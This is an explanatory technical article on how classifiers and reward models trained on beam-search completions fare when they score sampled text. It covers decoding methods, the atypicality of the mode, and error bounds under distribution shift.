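# Training classifiers and reward models on beam-search completions when they will score sampled text

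## What does the classifier see in training, and what does it see in use?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to produce an actual reply, summary or translation. Most decoding methods are forms of either sampling, which draws the text at random according to the probabilities, or beam search, which looks for a text of very high probability and returns the best one it finds. The same model, given the same prompt, can produce quite different text under the two. This difference matters when training a classifier, which here means any second model that learns from labelled outputs to score the first model's text. It may be an attribute classifier, which estimates something like whether a reply is toxic; a discriminator, which estimates whether a human or a machine wrote the text; or a reward model, which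 estimates how good people would find the text. If beam search produced the labelled outputs and sampling produces the text to be scored, the classifier has to work on text unlike the text it learned from.

This situation can arise without anyone planning it. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research wanted to filter out offensive chatbot replies, so they had crowdworkers try to goad chatbots into saying something unsafe and tag every bot reply as safe or unsafe. Their main chatbot used beam search. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages, including the human turns. A classifier trained on it then screened the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot changed the subject whenever the classifier detected a problem. On an adversarial test, human judges accepted 94.4% of the screened chatbot's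 responses, compared with 55.0% without screening. Training and use matched fairly well because the screened chatbot still used beam search.

Two years later another team trained a new classifier on the same conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used it to find offensive replies among those sampled from a different chatbot, built on a model called Gopher. So a classifier that had learned about bot replies at least partly from beam-search text now scored sampled text. This case doesn't show how much harm the mismatch did, if any, because the chatbots differed as well as the decoding, and about two thirds of the offensive messages in the training conversations came from humans. But anyone using that classifier to filter the sampling chatbot's replies would still have to decide how far to trust it.

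### From next-token probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete text is the product of these:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

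Decoding methods build text one token at a time because there are too many possible texts to list and choose from. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly 10⁴⁷⁰.

Plain sampling draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. As Aboulalaâ points out, the product rule makes a text built this way a true random draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. The problem is the tail, the thousands of tokens that are each very improbable. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at every position, the chance of avoiding them all over 500 tokens is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one in a million. Each bad token also becomes part of the context for everything after it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019)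 attributes the incoherence of purely sampled text to this tail.

Several adjustments change the tail of the distribution before a token is drawn. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a T below 1 favours the likely tokens and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when many continuations are reasonable. The Gopher chatbot used nucleus sampling with p = 0.8.

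Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. It is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero, and by convention T = 0 means greedy decoding. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats it as a distribution over next tokens with all the probability on one token.

Beam search is different in kind, because it compares partial texts and not just next tokens. With a beam width of k it runs as follows:

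1. Extend every partial text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary.
2. Score each extended text by its total probability so far (in practice, by the sum of the logarithms).
3. Keep the k highest-scoring texts and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the texts are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, says widths of 2 to 5 are usually sufficient. Beam search tries to find the mode, the single most probable complete text, but it may miss it because it never examines most of the possible texts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the region that beam search covers as thin and of high probability.

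Practical versions of beam search add rules to the basic algorithm. Every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, which penalises long texts, so many implementations divide the log-probability by some power of the length. The Facebook chatbot used a width of 10, required at least 20 tokens per reply, and blocked repeats of three-token sequences from the conversation or the reply itself. Labelling a data set "contains beam-search outputs" therefore doesn't specify the beam width, the length adjustment, the minimum length, or which repeats were blocked.

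### A two-token example

In a simple example, each text has two tokens. The model gives A a probability of 0.5 as the first token, B 0.4 and C 0.1. The most likely second token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B.

Greedy decoding takes A, which has the highest probability at 0.5, and then A's best continuation, producing a text with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step and drops C. At the second step it compares A's best continuation, at 0.20, with B's best, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and returns the text that starts with B. That text is the mode in this example, because no text starting with A has a probability above 0.20 and none starting with C has one above 0.10.

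Now run each method a thousand times on the same prompt. Beam search returns the B text a thousand times. Plain sampling returns it about 360 times, and the other 640 or so samples, 64%, are something else. About half of all samples start with A, and beam search never shows a text of that sort. The first token alone already separates the methods:

| Decoding method | Text starts with A | Text starts with B | Text starts with C |
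|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Sampling at T = 2 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.8 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding (T = 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In this example, lowering the sampling temperature does not bring samples closer to beam-search output, even though cold sampling and beam search both favour probable text. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves samples towards A, and at T = 0 every text starts with A, while beam search returns only B. Temperature sharpens one token choice at a time, so it cannot account for the near-certain continuation that follows B. A team therefore cannot imitate or avoid beam-search text simply by changing the temperature.

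The example also makes beam search look more representative of the model's output than it is for longer texts, because the most probable text becomes less typical as length grows. A single text can account for 36% of all samples when it is two tokens long, but not when it is a paragraph of ordinary prose. If the leading token had a probability of 0.5 at each of twenty positions, the text made of the leading tokens would turn up about once in a million samples. It could still be the most probable text, because every other text might be even rarer.

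Labelling all k texts that remain at the end of the search, instead of only the top one, helps little. In the two-token case, the two remaining texts have a combined probability of at least 0.56, but at realistic lengths, even five or ten of the most probable texts together account for almost none of the total probability.

### Three distributions

It takes three distributions to say precisely what has gone wrong when a classifier trained on the B text has to score everything else.

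The model distribution is the probability that the language model assigns to each complete output under plain sampling at T = 1. It doesn't depend on the decoding settings chosen to generate text. The training distribution is the distribution of outputs in the classifier's labelled training set, and the scored distribution is the distribution of outputs the classifier scores in use. All three also depend on the prompts. A change of prompts can make a classifier less accurate even when decoding stays the same, so isolating the effect of decoding requires holding the prompts fixed.

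Decoding settings separate the scored distribution from the model distribution. The same distinction applies to *BEAVER* (2025), a method for computing guaranteed bounds on how often a model's output satisfies some requirement. Temperature and truncation define the effective distribution of outputs, so a bound computed under one setting is guaranteed only for that setting. A classifier's measured accuracy is also specific to the decoding settings, so the claim "The classifier is 95% accurate on this model's outputs" is incomplete unless it includes how the outputs were generated.

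In the two-token example, labelling beam-search outputs gives a training distribution with all its mass on one text, while labelling plain samples gives one equal to the model distribution. If the deployed system uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.8, neither collection matches the distribution the classifier will score. A tenth of the plain samples start with C, and their labels are wasted because users will never receive those texts. The beam-search collection lacks every text that starts with A, and those make up 56% of what the classifier will score.

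The outputs a model produces can differ from those its classifier will score, because temperature, truncation, reranking or search changes which outputs reach the classifier. A team collecting training data will naturally want outputs that represent what the model produces, and plain samples at T = 1 do this. Beam-search completions do it less well because they represent only the neighbourhood of the mode, but they may be exactly right for training the classifier if the system in use also decodes by beam search.

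Sometimes the distribution a classifier will score is unknown. DeepSeek reports T = 0.6 and p = 0.95 for its open-weight model and uses the same temperature on its website. But according to Aboulalaâ, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose their products' settings. Someone building a discriminator for student essays has to guess those settings or collect text from the products.

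### Four uses of a classifier

The outputs a classifier scores in use depend on its job. As a filter, it scores one sampled output at a time and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. In best-of-n, it scores n complete samples for the same prompt, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In guided search, it scores unfinished outputs at each step, and the scores determine which ones the system continues. In reinforcement learning, its score is the reward, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

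The filter is closest to the plain case, because the sampler's settings fix the distribution it scores. Best-of-n also starts from ordinary samples, but the user receives only the output that the classifier scored highest, so an error on a rare kind of text can matter more than its rarity suggests. *GRAM* (2025), which proposes a general-purpose reward model, lists both this ranking of responses and reinforcement learning among the standard applications. In reinforcement learning, the scored distribution shifts during training because each update to the language model changes what it writes next. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fragility of reward models in this role mainly to trouble with text unlike their training data and a mismatch with human judgement.

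The name "beam search" is also used for guided search, which keeps the candidates that a classifier or reward model scores highest, rather than those most probable under the language model. *AgentRM* (2025), for example, uses it for a procedure that samples several candidate actions, scores the resulting states with a reward model, keeps the best few, samples new actions from each, and repeats. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, covers many methods of this type, which score single tokens or whole reasoning steps. Outputs from guided search need not be anywhere near the language model's mode. Below, "beam search" on its own means the search for probable text.

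A single classifier can serve in several of these roles. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), on summarisation and question generation, trained a discriminator to tell human-written text from a baseline model's beam-search outputs. The discriminator was then used both to guide searches and to grade their results. Some searches reranked partial texts at every step, while others reranked complete samples. A search guided by a discriminator could score well on that same discriminator while introducing new flaws. To address this, the study also graded the results with another discriminator, which was trained on the outputs of all the systems together and not used in any search.

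### Where beam search survives

How often a classifier trained on beam-search completions has to score sampled text depends on who still uses beam search. Holtzman and colleagues distinguished directed generation, where the input largely determines the output, as in translation, from open-ended generation, such as writing stories or continuing a passage. That distinction has held up. In *Beyond Tokens*, a 2026 survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues still recommend beam search for translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable. They consider it less suited to dialogue and stories, where it tends to repeat itself.

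Beam search remains the usual choice in machine translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) calls it the most widely used approach for neural systems, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites common practice as a reason to study beam search alone. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared beam search of width 5 with truncated sampling at T = 0.7 for translation with large language models, and found that beam search was much slower but gave consistently better translations.

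Speech recognition also uses beam search, but a wider beam takes computing power that could be used to run a larger model. *OWLS* (2025) compared speech models of several sizes with roughly equal computing budgets. The smallest, with 0.25 billion parameters and a beam width of 10, had a word error rate of 8.33%, while one with 9 billion parameters and greedy decoding had 4.52%.

By contrast, Aboulalaâ writes that beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and that the norm there is sampling with temperature and nucleus truncation. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs default to T = 1, and several frontier models now reject any sampling settings other than the defaults. A team that labels replies from these models gets whatever decoding the provider has chosen. A beam-search training set for a chat classifier is therefore likely to come from an older collection, like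 the Facebook conversations, or from an open-weight model that the team decoded itself.

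## How do beam-search completions differ from sampled ones?

When texts are longer than a few words, the mode (the most likely text) is rare and may look nothing like what the model usually produces. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. But all heads comes up roughly once in 10²² runs, while about 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

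If a coin with a 60% chance of heads is flipped 100 times, only one possible sequence is all heads, and about 1.4 × 10²⁸ have exactly 60 heads. Each of these is 11 million times less likely than all heads, but together they make up 8% of runs. Beam search with a width of 5 would return all heads and four sequences with a single tail each. Even a width of 5,000 would return only sequences with at least 98 heads.

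The difference also appears in the average probability per toss, which is easier to measure on text. Researchers usually report its inverse, called perplexity, so a low perplexity means probable text. The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1/0.6, or 1.67, while long random runs settle at about 1.96. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses a similar result for language models. As a sampled text grows longer, its average log-probability per token approaches a value set by the model's uncertainty as it generates the text. Samples therefore have a characteristic perplexity, and the mode has a lower one. Aboulalaâ calls this the likelihood trap.

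### A good model can have a bad mode

All heads is at least a legitimate run of the coin. The most probable text under a language model may be one that nobody would accept. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2024), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that this can happen even when the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. (MAP, for maximum a posteriori, is the technical name for decoding that seeks the mode.)

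Suppose a prompt has N equally good answers, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad answers instead, picked at random. A perfect model gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. A bad answer is then the mode whenever

ε > 10 / (N + 10)

For a simple sentence with 20 acceptable translations, a third of the training data would have to be bad for the most likely output to be bad. The abstract of a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, which lowers the threshold to a fraction of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a sampler would produce a bad abstract once in a trillion attempts, but a perfect search for the most likely output would produce one every time.

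The argument depends on there being few bad answers and many good ones. Yoshida and colleagues also give the opposite case, a distribution of 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. Samples contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none (0.9¹⁰⁰; the paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is a mistake). The mode has no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled. So beam-search text may be worse or cleaner than sampled text. It tends to over-represent faults that always take the same form and under-represent faults that take many forms.

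To find the real modes, the same team ran an exact search, which explores the possible texts one branch at a time and abandons a branch once it is less probable than the best complete text found so far. The mode was empty for 57.7% of the sentences given to a Chinese–English translation model and 28.7% of the openings given to a small story-writing model. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Two versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions had empty modes less often, 16% of the time for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable reply was a tag meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

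The translation model's most probable output was empty more often for longer source sentences. The probability of an empty output fell slowly as the source grew, but the probability of any one full translation fell much faster. LLaMA's non-empty most probable outputs were mostly answers to factual questions with a single correct answer.

Beam search often avoids the worst modes, partly because the search fails to find them and partly because its rules exclude them. The Facebook chatbot's 20-token minimum, for example, ruled out the empty reply. Yoshida and colleagues searched translation and story models for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, and the results were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. But a length rule wouldn't stop a model from repeating its prompt.

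### Probability and repetition in older models

The basic measurements of beam-search text come from older models. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, to continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and compared them with human-written text.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Similarity between passages |
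|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 |
| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |

A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase of at least two tokens three or more times in a row. The similarity score, self-BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a passage shares with the others.

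A perplexity of 1.48 means that beam search's tokens had a typical probability of 0.68. The typical probability was 0.08 for human text and 0.04 for plain samples, so human text is much closer to the samples than to beam search. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid saying the obvious, so good writing rarely stays predictable for many words in a row.

The loops arose because each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that GPT-2 would repeat it again, and beam search looks for probable text. Wider beams looped less, but largely because their passages were shorter, and at widths of 64 and above generation tended to stop immediately. A randomised version of beam search, also of width 16, had a perplexity of 19.20 and looped in only 0.32% of passages. This suggests that the looping comes from maximising probability rather than from keeping several partial texts.

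Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, attributed the poor replies that beam search produced from a dialogue model mainly to model errors, where the model scores the beam-search reply above the human one. They distinguished these from search errors, where the model scores the human reply higher but the search misses it. They based the attribution on the extremely low perplexity of the beam-search replies, which were generated with a beam width of 6. Only 10.6% of the three-word sequences in the beam-search replies were distinct, against 60.7% in human replies.

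Their explanation is label bias. The probabilities of the next word must add up to one, so when many words could follow, as after "Mr", each gets little probability. Text made of stock phrases avoids this loss of probability. In a further test, the model ranked the real human reply against 50 stock sentences unrelated to the conversation, such as "What do you do for a living?" The real reply came 44.7th on average.

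But the comparison alone can't establish "model error". A typical run of the biased coin is also less probable than all heads, even though the coin's probabilities are exactly right. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a test. It reports results for translation models deliberately overfitted until they predicted about 95% of the tokens in their training data. On sentences from that data, most human translations were still less probable than the beam-search output. Making a language model more accurate therefore doesn't necessarily make its most probable output more typical.

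### Translation and wider beams

In directed tasks such as translation, a very probable text is more likely to be a good one. He and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence they tested, excluding translations shorter than a quarter of the source. For about 70% of these sentences, beam search of width 5 gave a translation that was as good by their measure, and usually the same one. Where the two differed, the most probable translation tended to be worse. From English to German, exact search scored 27.33 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and beam search of width 5 scored 30.49.

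Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, measured the effect of width on three tasks. The scores Cohen and Beck report are BLEU for translation and captions and a similar overlap measure, ROUGE-1, for summaries:

| Task | Width 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
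| English–French translation | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarisation | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Image captions | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

All four do best at a width of 3 or 5. A wide beam can keep texts that begin with a very improbable token and continue with nearly certain ones, an extreme form of the B text in the two-token example. When Cohen and Beck barred the search from taking very improbable steps, wider beams no longer reduced quality. A copy of the source sentence is one such text, because the rest is easy to predict after the first few copied words. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* traces much of the damage from wide beams to training examples in which the "translation" is a copy of the source. These copies are the kind of concentrated noise that Yoshida and colleagues describe.

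BLEU falls on average, but the change varies a good deal between sentences. When He and colleagues increased the beam width from 5 to 100, BLEU fell for 530 of 3,004 English–German sentences, rose for 506, and stayed the same for the rest. So two beam-search data sets made from the same model can differ in a third of their outputs because of width alone.

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* found that beam-search translations had higher BLEU on average than even samples of similar probability. The models spread too much probability over possible translations, which made their samples poor. A beam-search translation can be better than nearly every sample and therefore atypical, with few of the mistakes that samples make.

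### What this does to a data set

Suppose a team wants 1,000 completions and labels all ten texts in the final beam for each of 100 prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the outputs of standard beam search as near-duplicates, so the ten labels for a prompt will mostly agree. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent labels that would be equally useful for estimating an average:

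effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of labels, m the number per prompt, and ρ the correlation between labels for the same prompt. If ρ is 0.9, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 110 independent labels. Labels for ten independent samples per prompt are also correlated, because the samples share a prompt, but less strongly. If ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 270 independent labels. A single sample for each of 1,000 prompts would give the full 1,000. These correlations are illustrative, and the true ones depend on the attribute.

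Diverse beam search is meant to reduce the duplication by splitting the beam into groups and penalising each group for tokens that earlier groups chose. In Wang, Liu and Liu's dialogue experiment, it raised the share of distinct three-word sequences across replies only from 10.6% to 11.9%. It may increase variety within a beam by more than that, but the replies it returned were still generic.

For very short answers, sampling produces more duplicates than beam search. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2025) drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. When the answer was two to four tokens long, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Beam search always returns ten different strings, and weighting them by their probabilities gave a better estimate of the model's uncertainty than sampling did. The advantage became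 negligible at about seven tokens. Beam search is therefore an efficient way to list the likely short answers, provided that the team keeps the probability weights.

Beam search can also leave out a common kind of reply entirely, which is harder to see in the data. If 5% of sampled replies are insulting, 1,000 samples should include about 50 insults, and even 100 samples have less than a 1% chance of including none. Beam search may return no insults at all, because it compares the probabilities of individual texts and doesn't add up those of similar texts. Suppose the 5% is spread evenly over a million different insulting replies, so that each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Ten polite replies with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each would be enough to fill a beam of width 10, and the data set would contain no insults for that prompt.

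Beam search can also make a rare attribute look common. A stock refusal that always uses the same words might account for only 1% of samples and still be the most probable single reply to nearly every prompt. An attribute's share of beam-search text is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share of samples, and may be too high or too low. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than measurement. For a real attribute, the size of the gap depends on how many different forms the attribute takes.

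### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Most current models have been further trained to follow instructions, which makes their output less varied. Yang and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities at each step. In 50 samples per prompt from Llama models, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output.

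When a model has fewer plausible continuations, decoding settings should matter less, and for large models they did. When Yang and colleagues switched from T = 0.6 and p = 0.9 to plain sampling, the untuned Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped more, from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative loss of 20%, although the paper's summary puts the typical loss for tuned models below 10%. None of these runs used beam search, so they are indirect evidence about how it differs from sampling.

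The branching factor allows a rough estimate of that gap. If it stays at 1.2, the uncertainty over a ten-token answer is the same as if the model chose among about six equally likely texts. For 100 tokens it is about 80 million texts, and for 500 about 4 × 10³⁹. So a beam of ten could cover most of the probability for a short answer but almost none for a reply of several paragraphs. Fadeeva and colleagues also found that coverage depended on length. The ten beams held at least 84% of the probability for 30–40% of questions with answers of up to three tokens, and for 22.7% of questions overall. The gap has probably narrowed for short answers, but it could still be large for long replies from a tuned model.

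Repetition loops have returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, and several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little. Developers therefore recommend temperatures between about 0.6 and 1, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes.

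Pipis and colleagues attribute part of the looping to imperfect learning. Suppose the right next step should have a probability of 0.7 and restating an earlier fact 0.3. A model that can't tell the right step from four other candidates gives each of the five 0.14, so restating the fact becomes the most likely choice, and greedy decoding keeps choosing it. Sampling still attempts one of the five steps 70% of the time. Yoshida and colleagues showed that a model's most likely output can be bad even without such errors, but in Pipis and colleagues' experiments the student model looped far more than its teacher, so learning errors must also contribute.

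These experiments used greedy decoding, and beam search might not loop as often. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that beam search eliminated repetition loops in a deployed system, but only with early stopping, which ends the search once it has enough finished texts. Two data sets made with the same model, prompts and beam width could therefore contain very different amounts of repetition if only one used early stopping.

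## Why does training on beam-search completions bias a classifier?

A classifier that had learned the correct rule would score sampled text equally well, despite the loops, stock phrases and missing insults of its beam-search training data. Whether the mismatch causes errors depends on how the classifier scores texts that were rare or absent in training, and elementary probability shows that the training data can guarantee little about those scores.

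### Error under two distributions

Let x be a prompt together with a reply, and let L(x) be the classifier's expected loss on x, a number from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong). For a yes-or-no attribute, L(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer differs from the label. The expected error is the average loss, with each text weighted by how often it occurs:

training error = Σ P_train(x) · L(x)

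scored error = Σ P_scored(x) · L(x)

"Training error" here means the error over the whole training distribution, which can be estimated on held-out beam-search completions. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) call this the source error, and they call the error on the distribution where the classifier will be used the target error.

Both formulas use the same L(x) because they assume covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of texts changes but the correct label for each text stays the same. This is reasonable for an attribute like insultingness, because whether a text is insulting doesn't depend on how it was generated. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops the assumption and defines both errors over texts and labels jointly, which allows for noisy labels and for labelling rules that change.

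### What a low training error guarantees

Subtracting one error from the other gives

scored error − training error = Σ [P_scored(x) − P_train(x)] · L(x)

A text that is more common in use than in training has a positive bracket, and because L(x) is at most 1, it adds at most the bracket itself. A text that is rarer in use has a negative bracket and adds at most zero. The difference therefore cannot exceed the sum of the positive brackets, which is called the total variation distance between the two distributions. The same argument with the distributions swapped limits the difference in the other direction, so

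|scored error − training error| ≤ total variation distance

Ben-David and colleagues prove a looser bound, with twice this distance and an extra term for any change in the labelling rule. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, explain that the factor of two is unnecessary because a loss is never negative. In their example of two overlapping distributions, the tighter bound limits the rise in error to 0.62, while the looser one gives 1.24, which is no limit because the error can't rise by more than 1.

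Suppose beam search returns a single text y* for a prompt and the deployed system uses plain sampling. The training distribution puts all its probability on y*, while sampling gives y* probability p(y*). The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1 − p(y*), which is the probability that sampling produces a text other than y*, one the classifier never sees in training for that prompt. With several prompts, the distance is the average of 1 − p(y*) over them.

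In the two-token example, p(y*) was 0.36, so a classifier with no errors on the beam-search text could have an error rate anywhere from 0 to 64% on samples. If samples reproduce y* once in a million attempts, the upper limit is 99.9999%. These limits apply when beam search finds the mode, which is the most favourable case. If it misses the mode, it returns less probable text, and the distance from the sampling distribution is larger.

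Measured probabilities are as small as this suggests. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023), a thesis that covers the exact searches on LLaMA-7B described above, reports an average probability of an empty reply of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for LLaMA-7B, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for Alpaca and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for Guanaco. If the empty reply is the mode and has a probability of that size, the distance is at least 0.9998.

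How much the guarantee means depends on how many acceptable answers a prompt has, as well as on length. When Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its most probable reply was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. When it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its most probable reply was empty. The recitation has essentially one correct answer, but the paragraph could be written in countless ways, as most long replies could.

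Very short answers are an exception. If a team labels all ten beam-search completions and weights them by their probabilities, the distance is 1 minus their combined probability. For some trivia questions, Fadeeva and colleagues' ten completions had a combined probability of at least 84%, so the distance is at most 0.16.

### Why the real error is usually smaller

The total variation distance treats two texts that differ by one comma as being as different as two unrelated texts. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 twenty times to write a haiku, and 17 of the results contained the string "whispers". A classifier trained on one of those haikus would probably handle the others, but the bound counts every variant missing from the training data as a possible error.

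Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace the distance with one that depends on the family of classifiers under consideration. Take any two classifiers from the family and measure how often they disagree on training texts and how often on scored texts. Let D be the largest gap between those two rates over all such pairs. Then

scored error ≤ training error + D + λ

where λ is the lowest total of the two errors that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If the family contains only simple rules, such as weighted word counts, no two of them can disagree about an arbitrary set of texts, and D may be much smaller than the total variation distance. A large λ means that no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, so a low training error is no reason to expect a low scored error.

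Ben-David and colleagues tried the idea on Amazon reviews, training linear classifiers on word and word-pair counts to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The target was clothing reviews, and the source was reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware. To estimate the distance between two product categories, they trained another linear classifier to tell the categories apart, without using the sentiment labels. More distant sources led to higher error on clothing. The bound was too loose to give a useful estimate of the error, because the distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs, but it ranked the sources in a useful order.

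The reviews differed in subject, not in decoding, so the experiment supports only the general principle. Its classifiers also had only about 1,600 weights, whereas a modern classifier built on a language model is flexible enough that D could be close to the full distance. Siry and colleagues point out that neural networks can memorise random labels, and they doubt that a bound based on the size of the family can describe them realistically. A large classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar text depends on its earlier training and on which of many possible rules the training procedure tends to find.

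### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a classifier of factual errors meets two kinds of reply, plain ones that use familiar phrasing and unusual ones that don't:

| Kind of reply | Classifier's error | Share of training set | Share of scored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 95% | 40% |
| Unusual | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The classifier's error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4% on the training distribution and 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% = 18.8% on the scored distribution. The overall error rate is more than five times as high, even though the error rate on each kind of reply is the same.

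A held-out test wouldn't reveal this if the test replies also came from beam search. Its result would be close to 3.4%, and a larger test set would only bring it closer.

The gap of 15.4 percentage points is the product of two differences. The share of unusual replies rises by 55 points, and the classifier's error rate is 28 points higher on unusual replies than on plain ones (0.55 × 28 = 15.4). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. The bound would allow the error rate to rise by 55 points, because it must also hold for a classifier that is always right on plain replies and always wrong on unusual ones.

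A classifier trained mostly on unusual replies and used mostly on plain ones would instead look worse in testing than in use. This can happen when a team trains the classifier on sampled replies and uses it on beam-search output, although beam search also produces oddities, such as loops, that would rarely appear in the samples.

The example assumes the 30% error on unusual replies. Training on beam-search text could produce this error in at least four ways.

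### Capacity spent on common texts

Covariate shift doesn't automatically lead to a wrong rule. Shimodaira analysed the problem in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation of the main point. Suppose the classifier outputs a probability for each label and some setting θ* of its parameters gives exactly the right probabilities. With the usual logarithmic loss, any other setting θ has an expected loss on a text x that is higher by

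KL(p_θ*(label | x) ‖ p_θ(label | x)) ≥ 0

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far θ's probabilities are from the correct ones, and it is never negative. The correct rule, θ*, is therefore at least as good as θ on every text, so it is also at least as good on average, whether the texts come from beam search or sampling.

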